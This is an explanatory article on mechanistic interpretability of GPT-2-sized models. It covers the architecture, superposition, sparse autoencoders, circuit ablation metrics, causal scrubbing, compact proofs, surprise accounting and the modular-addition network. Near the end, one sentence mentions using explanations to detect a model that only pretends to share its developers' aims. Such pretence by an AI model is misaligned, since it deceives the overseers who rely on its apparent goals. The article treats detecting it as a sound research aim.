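# Reverse-engineering small language models in full, and when a GPT-2-sized model might be interpreted

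## What is inside a GPT-2-sized language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares it to turning a compiled program back into source code, although a neural network never had source code. Developers design a training process, which sets the millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. Most research in the field looks for the parts responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a repeated name. A smaller body of work aims to account for every part of a network.

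The usual target for reverse-engineering a language model in full is GPT-2, a family of four models that OpenAI released in stages from February 2019. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, and the largest has about 1.5 billion parameters. A "GPT-2-sized model" is any language model of roughly that size or ability, including models that researchers train from scratch to be easier to interpret.

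### From a prompt to a prediction

GPT-2's only output is a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Nanda uses the example prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which " Paris" would complete.

Before the network runs, a separate program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from GPT-2's fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. OpenAI built this vocabulary by starting from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merging a common adjacent pair into a new entry. As a result, a frequent word is a single token (together with the space before it), while "antidisestablishmentarianism" is split into five.

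Each token has its own row of 768 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. The network looks up that row and adds a second row of 768 numbers that depends only on the token's position in the text, which can be up to 1,024 tokens long. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At the start, the vector at " in" encodes only that token's identity and position. By the last layer, it has to produce a high probability for " Paris", so information about the tower has to reach it from elsewhere.

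Attention heads carry it there by moving information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each of the 12 layers begins with 12 heads working in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats which positions a head reads from separately from what it copies. To set the positions, the head multiplies the vector at " in" by a learned matrix to get a "query" of 64 numbers. It multiplies the vector at every position so far by another matrix to get a "key" of 64 numbers for each. A position's score is the dot product of the query and its key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64). A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. If " Tower" scored 4 and the only other position scored 1, their weights would be 0.95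 and 0.05.

What the head copies depends on two further matrices. One compresses the vector at each position into a "value" of 64 numbers; the head averages the values using the weights; the other matrix expands the average back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at " in". In symbols, the output at position i is

Σ (over j ≤ i) a_ij · x_j · W_V · W_O

where x_j is the vector at position j after normalisation, a_ij the weight that position i gives to position j, and W_V and W_O the value and output matrices. (The formula leaves out constant terms, called biases.) The query and key matrices appear only inside a_ij, so a researcher can examine where a head reads and what it copies as two smaller problems.

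After the heads, each layer has an MLP, which processes the vector at each position separately using 3,072 neurons. Each neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. It takes the dot product of its input weights with the vector and applies a function called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by the result and adds them to the residual stream. In effect, each neuron is a rule of the form "to the extent that this pattern is present, add that vector".

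In Nanda's example, early layers combine "Eiffel" and "Tower" at the " Tower" position and look up a location, and a later head moves that location to " in". He uses the example to illustrate how the parts can divide the work, not to report measurements of GPT-2 small.

A LayerNorm comes before every attention step, every MLP and the final read-out. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts each number by learned constants. The division makes the network harder to reverse-engineer, because the effect of any one part depends on everything else in the stream.

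After the last layer, the network takes the dot product of the final vector with each row of the embedding matrix, the same matrix GPT-2 uses to embed its input tokens. This gives 50,257 scores, called logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Since every part only adds to the stream, the logit for " Paris" is a sum of contributions from the heads, the MLPs and the original embedding. Ferrando and colleagues describe this sum as an important tool for locating the parts behind a prediction. The contributions add up this way only if one treats the last LayerNorm's divisor as a constant, and the sum leaves out the indirect effects a part has by changing the input of later layers.

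Researchers measure the quality of a model's predictions by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. The unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. If the next token is " Paris", a probability of 0.5 for it gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the paper that introduced GPT-2, gives results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, the smallest GPT-2 model reached a perplexity of 37.5 and the largest 17.5, or 3.62 and 2.86 nats per word.

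Trained GPT-2 models can perform almost as well without LayerNorm. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that further training can remove it from every GPT-2 model, and that doing so raises the largest model's loss by only 0.03 nats.

### Counting the parts

The parameter count of GPT-2 small follows from the dimensions above. The token embeddings have 50,257 × 768 = 38.6 million parameters, and the position embeddings have 1,024 × 768 = 0.8 million. Each layer has 2.36 million parameters in its attention heads and 4.72 million in its MLP. With the LayerNorm parameters, that makes 7.09 million per layer, or 85.1 million for all twelve. Adding the final LayerNorm brings the total to 124,439,808, matching the online calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*. The embeddings, which are lookup tables, make up nearly a third of the model. The attention heads, which introductions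 to the subject emphasize most, make up less than a quarter.

Other sources give different parameter counts for the same network. The 2019 paper lists 117 million, which was a counting error according to the notes in OpenAI's *gpt-2* code repository. The documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for examining such models, lists "80M", presumably because it leaves out the embeddings. The table uses the corrected sizes from OpenAI's follow-up post of August 2019 and the number of heads per layer from the *Model Selection Guide*, a web tutorial.

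| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width of residual stream | Attention heads | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 144 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 384 | 98,304 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 720 | 184,320 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 307,200 |

A full explanation of the smallest model therefore has to cover 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons, plus the embeddings and the LayerNorms. A small team could work through the 144 heads by hand, whatever standard of explanation it adopted. Working through the 36,864 neurons would not be hopeless either, if each neuron did one describable thing.

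### Why neurons are poor units of explanation

Individual neurons mostly don't correspond to single features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input). "This text is Python code" could be a feature, and so could "this token ends the phrase 'Eiffel Tower'". There was a decent reason to hope that neurons and features would match, because GELU acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons special in a way that the 768 coordinates of the residual stream are not. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, recounts how single neurons turned out to respond to several kinds of feature, which the field calls polysemanticity. Nanda's example is a neuron that activates on pictures of dice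 and pictures of poets.

The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the network needs to keep track of three features: Python code, Bible verses and excerpts from *Harry Potter*. It can give Python the activations (1, 0), the Bible (0, 1) and *Harry Potter* (1, 1). A later layer can then recover each feature with a simple formula, in which any negative result counts as zero:

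| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Python: n₁ − n₂ | Bible: n₂ − n₁ | *Harry Potter*: n₁ + n₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bible verse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Harry Potter* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Python code that prints a Bible verse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are correct. The fourth is wrong, but the scheme is still worthwhile if such inputs are rare. If each feature were present in one text in a hundred, independently of the others, Python and the Bible would appear together in one text in ten thousand.

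A researcher who examined only neuron 1 would find it active on two unrelated subjects, Python and *Harry Potter*. The description "neuron 1 detects Python" would be false, and adding "or *Harry Potter*" would make it true but useless, because no later formula uses that combination as such. The three meaningful objects are directions in the plane of the two neurons, and only two of them coincide with a neuron.

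Nanda points out that some superposition is almost unavoidable in GPT-2 small, because the residual stream has 768 dimensions and the vocabulary alone has about 50,000 entries. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads, too, serve several unrelated purposes. They leave open whether superposition truly describes what networks do or is only a productive way to think about them.

### Taking the network apart

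A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The best-known example, the induction circuit, uses two attention heads. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, some lines later, "Ada" again. At the position of " Lovelace", a head in an early layer records that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer gives most of its weight to the position with that record and copies the token there, which raises the probability of " Lovelace". The circuit continues any repeated sequence, even one containing a name that did not occur in training.

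Saying that a circuit produces a behaviour is a causal claim. The standard test is ablation, which means replacing a part's output with zero, an average or its value on another input, and seeing what changes. If zeroing one head lowers the probability of " Paris" from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss on that token rises by 1.6 nats, so the head matters here. But the head may never output zero in normal use, and some of the increase may come from that. A less disruptive test runs the network on "The Colosseum is in", records the head's output, and inserts it into the run on the Eiffel Tower. If the prediction moves towards " Rome", the head was carrying the location.

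Ablation needs a list of parts to ablate, and superposition makes the architecture's own list a bad one. Hence the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

where the d's are learned directions, b is a constant vector and the f's say how strongly each feature is present. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises the use of many non-zero f's. In the two-neuron example, an SAE with three dictionary entries would write (1, 1) as one unit of *Harry Potter* rather than as Python plus the Bible, because one active feature is cheaper than two. For the real model, Bloom, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, published dictionaries of 24,576 features for vectors of 768 numbers.

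The sum is only approximate, and the error is not small. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test that replaced GPT-2 small's activations with SAE reconstructions. Performance fell by 10% when the SAEs had task-specific training and by 40% when they were trained on the full range of text. An SAE also describes only what a vector contains at one point in the network, not how the weights produced it.

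A transcoder partly fills that gap. It is an auxiliary network trained to approximate an MLP's outputs from the same inputs, using features of which only a few are active at a time. One feature might respond to the end of the phrase "Eiffel Tower" and add the information "located in Paris", a computation that the real MLP could have spread over dozens of neurons. Because the transcoder learns to match the MLP's outputs, it may not follow the same steps.

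### Why GPT-2 small became the usual test model

Researchers study GPT-2 mostly for practical reasons. OpenAI has let anyone download the weights since February 2019, and the model runs on an ordinary processor. The *Model Selection Guide* adds that GPT-2 models are the most studied in interpretability and that good tools and tutorials exist for them. This earlier work makes new research easier. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page, part of a public site for browsing features, lists six releases of SAEs for the model between December 2023 and July 2024, from OpenAI among others, which later researchers can use instead of training their own. But the guide also notes that OpenAI never released snapshots from the training run and that the architecture is dated.

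GPT-2 small is also weak by current standards. The model card *gpt2-small-fineweb-edu-10b* describes a new 124-million-parameter model trained to about GPT-2's 2019 level. It warns that the model cannot follow instructions, makes things up, reasons weakly and is much less capable than modern small models. GPT-3, released in 2020 and now long out of date, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2 small. Explaining every part of GPT-2 small would not explain the systems that people use in 2026.

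Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that a model 1% the size of GPT-3, about the size of GPT-2 XL, predicts the next token better than humans do. Nobody has a hand-written program for this task to compare with the network, so researchers reverse-engineering the model cannot know in advance what the recovered "source code" should look like.

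## When would a language model count as fully understood?

Researchers have not agreed on what it would mean to understand a network fully, so the strength of a claim to have explained one depends on the test used. The weakest tests require only that a single behaviour survive after researchers switch off most of the network. The strongest require a mathematical proof, or an account of the weights that leaves nothing surprising. Any ranking of the tests is rough, because they measure different things and an explanation can pass a stricter test while failing a looser one.

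### Switching off everything outside the circuit

The usual test of a circuit is to ablate every part of the network outside it and see whether the behaviour remains. The most studied case is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022. It completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the keys to", where the right answer is " Ann". They scored the circuit by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. If the difference is 3.0 in the full model and 2.4 with the circuit alone (invented numbers), the circuit recovers 80% of it. They reported that their circuit recovered 87%.

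Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the procedure. Ablating a part requires choosing what value to substitute, whether to replace the part's output everywhere or only in the input to one particular later part, and whether to do so at every token position. Each choice changed the score, and some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version of the test closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed gave a median well above 100%, which means that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

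The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0 (again invented). Averaging first and then dividing gives 89%, while dividing first and then averaging gives 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides the fact that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

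The right ablation method depends on what counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues tested ablation methods on tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct algorithm was known in advance. One of these transformers reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". It has a connection that carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. If researchers replace the connection's value with its value from another input, nothing changes, and the connection seems irrelevant. If they replace it with zero, the network breaks. The connection belongs in the circuit only if working out the position is part of the task, so researchers who choose one of these ablations are implicitly deciding whether it is.

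The same goes for the sentences about Ann and Tom. An average over similar sentences still contains the information that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, describes a stricter version that takes the averages over the whole range of text the model trained on, so the circuit has to supply everything specific to the task.

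A circuit can also survive ablation and still contain parts it doesn't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* adds tests of whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. In two of the six published circuits it examines, removing 20% of the connections made little difference.

### What 95% recovered can hide

For explanations that cover more than one narrow task, researchers usually measure the loss instead of a logit difference. They run the model three times: intact, with some part ablated, and with the explanation's version of that part in its place. The score is

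loss recovered = (ablated loss − explained loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

so 100% means that the replacement is as good as the original, and 0% that it is no better than the ablation. Here are some invented numbers for one explanation, scored against two different ablations:

| | Original loss | Explained loss | Ablated loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe ablation | 3.50 | 3.85 | 10.50 | 6.65 / 7.00 = 95% |
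| Mild ablation | 3.50 | 3.85 | 4.50 | 0.65 / 1.00 = 65% |

The explanation and the model are the same in both rows. The first score is higher only because the severe ablation damages the model so much that almost any explanation scores well by comparison.

The missing 5% is also larger than it sounds. An increase of 0.35 nats raises the perplexity from 33 to 47. The smallest and largest GPT-2 models differ by 0.76 nats per word on WikiText-103. The units are not quite the same, but the "95% explained" model has lost roughly half as much as the improvement from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest.

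A high average score can also hide the loss of a whole ability, which may be the rare behaviour someone wanted to know about. Suppose a model needs a skill on one token in a thousand, and leaving that skill out of the explanation raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The average loss rises by only 0.005 nats, and the explanation still recovers 99.9% against the severe ablation.

### Predicting activations from written descriptions

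Most explanations of features are sentences, such as "active on the last token of the phrase 'Eiffel Tower'". To test an explanation, one can give it and a text to a simulator (in practice another language model), which predicts how active the feature is at each token. One then replaces the real values in the network with these predictions. If the explanation is right, the network should work about as well as before. Gao proposes this test as a measure of feature quality.

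This test is much harder to pass than the reconstruction test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE receives the real activations and only has to reconstruct them, whereas here the written descriptions have to convey everything the network needs. The description "detects Python code" would fail for a neuron that also responds to *Harry Potter*, and so would a vague one such as "often active on nouns", which gives the simulator little information. But a network could pass with perfect descriptions of when every feature is active and no explanation of how the weights produce those activations.

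### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of the computation itself includes claims about what does and doesn't matter to each part. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, introduced a procedure for testing these claims. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of steps and specifies which part of the network carries out each one. Redwood's example is a network that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the same for the second, and part D combines the two checks with an "or", while the third number and part C are irrelevant.

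If the hypothesis is right, A's output on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its output on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's output should be interchangeable with its output on any other input. The algorithm starts at the network's output and works backwards. At each part, it draws a random input from all those that the hypothesis treats as equivalent and uses the part's value on that input. It makes all these swaps in the same run, then measures the loss. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, which gives the test more chances to show that it is wrong.

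Redwood replaced a part's value with its value on another randomly chosen input, rather than with zero or an average, because the claim being tested is that the part carries no relevant information about the current input. This swap removes any such information and keeps everything else about the part's behaviour the same.

In a two-layer model without MLPs, the textbook account of induction, the two-head circuit from the "Ada Lovelace" example, recovered only 35% of the performance on text where induction is likely to help. It recovered 86% after the researchers revised it to let the later head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to let information flow along several more paths. For a network that checks whether brackets balance, their most detailed hypothesis recovered 72%, and a less detailed one recovered 88%.

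Those percentages need the same caution as any other loss-recovered figure. The bracket network's original loss was 0.0003. If the ablated loss were, for illustration, 1 nat, recovering 88% would still leave a loss of 0.12, which is 400 times the original.

False explanations can pass causal scrubbing too. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A network may also use a rule of thumb and have other parts that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, those parts only hurt performance, so an explanation that ignores them can look complete. Redwood suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever that changes the score most.

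Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, in his view because they are bad. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network that isn't a toy, and would rather judge interpretability by whether it helps with practical tasks. Another researcher replied that the method had worked decently on many tiny models, including one that does modular arithmetic, whose published explanation held up well. Both can be right, since their claims concern networks of different sizes.

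### A proof that is shorter than checking every case

Causal scrubbing replaces whatever an explanation ignores with random values, while a proof has to assume the worst possible values for those parts. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use such proofs to grade explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write a program that computes a number from a network's weights, and they prove that, for any weights, the network's accuracy is at least that number. The explanation determines which shortcuts the program can take. They then grade the proof by how much computation it takes to check and how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the real one.

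One can always prove a network's accuracy without understanding it, by running it on every possible input and counting its correct answers. Running it on half the inputs can guarantee an accuracy of up to 50%. An explanation shows understanding only if it gives a better guarantee than this kind of testing for the same amount of computation. GPT-2 small has about 10^4,814 possible full-length inputs, which is far too many to test one by one.

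Small terms that an explanation omits can add up and weaken a proof of the model's accuracy. As an invented example, suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits and the explanation omits 100 terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. If the signs are random, the terms typically total about 1, which is too little to change the answer. But the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all count against the right answer and total 10, so it guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues call such omitted terms structureless and consider them a key obstacle. For the very small transformer they studied, one of the shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy of 70%, while the true accuracy was 99.9%.

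In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross said that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and turned into a way to measure understanding. He thinks the measure would be especially useful for automated interpretability. When a language model labels another model's neurons, it is hard to know how far to trust the labels, but anyone can check a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score explanations from any other method for accuracy and simplicity. However, the score doesn't include the effort of finding the proof, and a proof can be short by this measure even if a person couldn't follow it.

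### Leaving nothing surprising

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, keeps the idea of a mathematical explanation but drops the demand for certainty. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) presents this approach as a combination of interpretability and formal verification. In ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), an explanation of a model is a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the model's accuracy or loss deduced from the weights without running the model on samples. It is easy to produce a bad estimate, such as "10% accurate" for a model that chooses among ten options.

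Surprise accounting tells good estimates from bad ones by counting in bits, where an event of probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. The total has two parts: whatever was surprising in the calculation behind the estimate, and whatever is still surprising about the model's real accuracy once one has the estimate. Take an invented network that answers 100 yes-or-no questions, all correctly:

| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
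|---|---|---|---|
| None (each answer is a coin flip) | 0 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Check all 100 answers one by one | 100 bits | 0 bits | 100 bits |
| Check the signs of 10 weights, which implies that each answer is right with probability 0.8 | 10 bits | 32 bits | 42 bits |
| Check the signs of 30 weights, which implies that every answer is right | 30 bits | 0 bits | 30 bits |

Checking each case is no better than having no explanation, because it only moves the surprise from one column to the other.

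ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. Roughly, if one in 2³⁰ random settings of the weights would do as well as the trained network, training supplied 30 bits, and the last row of the table counts as a full understanding. No explanation could be expected to give a lower total, because training did produce something that unlikely. ARC has applied the count to a real network with 10 parameters and got about 40 bits.

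Nobody knows the number of bits of optimisation in larger networks, but it can't exceed the size of the weights, which is about 4 billion bits for GPT-2 small at 32 bits per parameter. An explanation with more surprise than this has certainly failed, though one with less may also have failed.

ARC also uses an easier test, in which a mechanistic estimate must come as close to the true accuracy as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling takes little computation and works well, so even this test is hard to pass, and ARC has not passed it for a network with a few hundred parameters.

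### A program that does the same job

Neither proofs nor estimates require anyone to say in plain terms what the network does. A more intuitive standard is that a person should be able to write a program, without copying the weights, that predicts text as well as the model. This can be tested by comparing the losses of the program and the model on text that was not used to build either.

Such a program is weaker evidence about the network than it seems, though. It could be a huge table of word sequences, which nobody would call understanding, or it could be elegant but work in a completely different way from the network. ARC has built a small network by hand that outperforms a trained one on the same task, but does not regard it as an explanation of the trained network, because most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it.

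Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, set out what else the program would have to satisfy. They divide the network into stages (its layers, for example) and the program into the same number of steps. They also need two translations: one from the activations after each stage to the program's symbols, and one back again. Four axioms then have to hold at every stage i, each on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs:

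| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the first i steps of the program and the first i stages of the network separately. They arrive at the same symbols. |
| Component equivalence | Give step i the network's own activations from the stage before, in translation. Its result agrees with stage i. |
| Prefix replaceability | Run the first i steps of the program, translate back into activations, and let the network finish. The final output is unchanged. |
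| Component replaceability | Substitute step i for stage i alone. The final output is unchanged. |

The prefix axioms are needed because errors accumulate. If each of twelve steps disagrees with its own stage on a different 1% of inputs, the whole program can go wrong on 12% of them, so prefix equivalence fails badly even though component equivalence holds with ε at 1%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known explanation of a modular addition network came with evidence for the component axioms but not for the prefix axioms.

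The axioms are easy to check, because anyone can estimate ε by running the comparisons on a test set. The axioms do not cover whether a person can read the program, which Palumbo and colleagues regard as subjective and hard to formalise. They also say that the four axioms may not be sufficient.

### One network, many explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested the assumption that reverse-engineering a network has a single right answer, using networks small enough to examine nearly every candidate. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in many equivalent ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same result but use different intermediate steps.

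The researchers first looked for circuits in a tiny network and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 different ways on average, all consistent with the activations, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of the network. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where swapping values had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places in total, including some for each algorithm.

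As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since they perform many tasks with the same weights. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that these networks are far from language models, and argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple readings to disappear at scale should show why it would.

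If the aim is to predict or control the network, several explanations may be fine as long as they all predict correctly. Having several explanations matters more for a claim to know how the network computes its answers, because two incompatible accounts of that can't both be true. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave just one, because several are often about equally simple. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop as a foundation for the field in *Causal Abstraction*. It requires an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states, whereas a circuit can ignore most of them. That would remove the choice between 85 circuits, but not necessarily the choice between readings of a circuit, which are more numerous for larger circuits.

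### Could anyone understand all of it?

Gao wants the field to aim for full understanding anyway. He admits that nobody has a watertight definition of it, but says this isn't what holds the work back. Every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest metrics he and his colleagues can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones, and progress means moving to stronger ones over time. He doesn't name the strongest metrics, but they can't include causal scrubbing on toy networks, where Redwood's scores were well above zero. A worst-case guarantee for a language model could be one of them, since small errors accumulate until the guarantee is worthless. Gao adds that researchers have little incentive to move to stronger metrics, because the same effort then produces results that look no better than older ones.

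A commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is out of reach if it means that one person could answer any question about the model. That person would have to hold all of the model's detail in their head, and models absorb more of the world's detail than a human mind can hold.

A weaker standard would require the person to answer only one question at a time, looking up whatever is relevant. The commenter thinks this fails too, because being certain of an answer requires knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, so the person again needs all the detail. A still weaker standard would accept answers that are well supported but not certain. According to the commenter, even those are hard to get, because later parts of a model compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one, and some heads push against the right answer. The commenter adds that, with the standard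 this weak, it is unclear what still distinguishes the ambitious project from the pragmatic interpretability it was supposed to surpass.

The first step of this argument seems right even for GPT-2 small, because nobody is going to memorise descriptions of the tens of thousands of SAE features at each of its layers. The second step is stronger for some questions than for others. A demonstration is enough to show that the model can use the Eiffel Tower's location to predict " Paris", but finding out whether anything else in the model affects that prediction requires a search of the whole network. Most of the safety questions people hope to answer are of this second kind.

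Another commenter, a mathematician, suggested that each region of the data might have its own explanation, with no single explanation covering them all. Someone could then answer each question correctly and still have no explanation of the model as a whole.

The objection has less force against standards that don't involve a human reader. A computer can check a compact proof, and surprise accounting adds up bits whether or not anyone understands the whole argument. Redwood also hoped to use explanations that no person would need to understand, for instance to detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Under such standards, though, "fully understood" no longer describes anybody's state of mind. ARC accepts this and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

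## Which small networks have been explained completely, and what did it take?

Researchers have come closest to completely explaining tiny networks that each do a single mathematical task. The best known adds two numbers modulo 113, returning the remainder after dividing their sum by 113 (100 + 20 gives 7). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported that they had fully reverse-engineered it. Their explanation did well on the tests they used, but later researchers found that similar networks use a different algorithm, and that nobody had explained how the neurons carry out their part of the computation.

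### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, an MLP of 512 neurons, and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. These dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters, roughly 1/550 of GPT-2 small. It has no LayerNorm, and its neurons use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The input is three tokens, "a b =", and at the "=" the network produces a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so it had to generalize to the rest.

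The algorithm arranges the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds by turning. To add 100 and 20, it turns 100 steps and then 20 more, passing the starting point and stopping at 7, so the network doesn't need to subtract 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which places numbers along a line.

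The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it needs some trigonometry to add two angles:

1. The embedding matrix turns each number n into cos θn and sin θn. Here θ is 360° × k/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two inputs, using the identities cos θ(a+b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb and sin θ(a+b) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb.
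3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos θ(a+b) cos θc + sin θ(a+b) sin θc. This equals cos θ(a+b−c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The network does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

The second step is the hard one, because it multiplies one input by the other and most of a transformer only adds. An attention head can multiply, since its output is an attention weight times a copied value. In two of the heads, both the weight and the value are waves of the same frequency, so their product contains terms like cos θa cos θb. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns, and together they copy the embeddings into the residual stream at greater strength. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the training penalty on large weights keeps the embeddings small, and that these two heads compensate.

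### One sum by hand

With a modulus of 12, the circle is an ordinary clock face. Take 7 + 8, which should give 3. At frequency 1 each step is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°:

- 7 becomes cos = −0.87, sin = −0.50
- 8 becomes cos = −0.50, sin = −0.87

The identities then give

cos of the sum = (−0.87)(−0.50) − (−0.50)(−0.87) = 0

sin of the sum = (−0.50)(−0.50) + (−0.87)(−0.87) = 1

An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or three steps. The first row of the table gives the resulting score for each candidate answer. The second row gives the scores at frequency 5, where each step is 150°.

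| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | **1** | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| Frequency 5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.87 | **1** | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 0 | **2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The right answer scores highest at frequency 1, but answers 2 and 4 score almost as high. At frequency 5, the near misses are 8 and 10. Because the two frequencies have different near misses, these cancel when the scores are added, and the right answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1.

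Modulo 113, with only a single frequency, the right answer would score less than 0.002 above the next-best answer. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores puts it far below the right answer.

### The evidence from inside the network

Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights. Any table indexed by the numbers 0 to 112 can be written as a sum of waves, and most tables would need all 56 frequencies. The embedding matrix has sizeable components at only six, and later parts of the network use only five of those. Ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the weights from the neurons to the logits with an error of under 0.55%.

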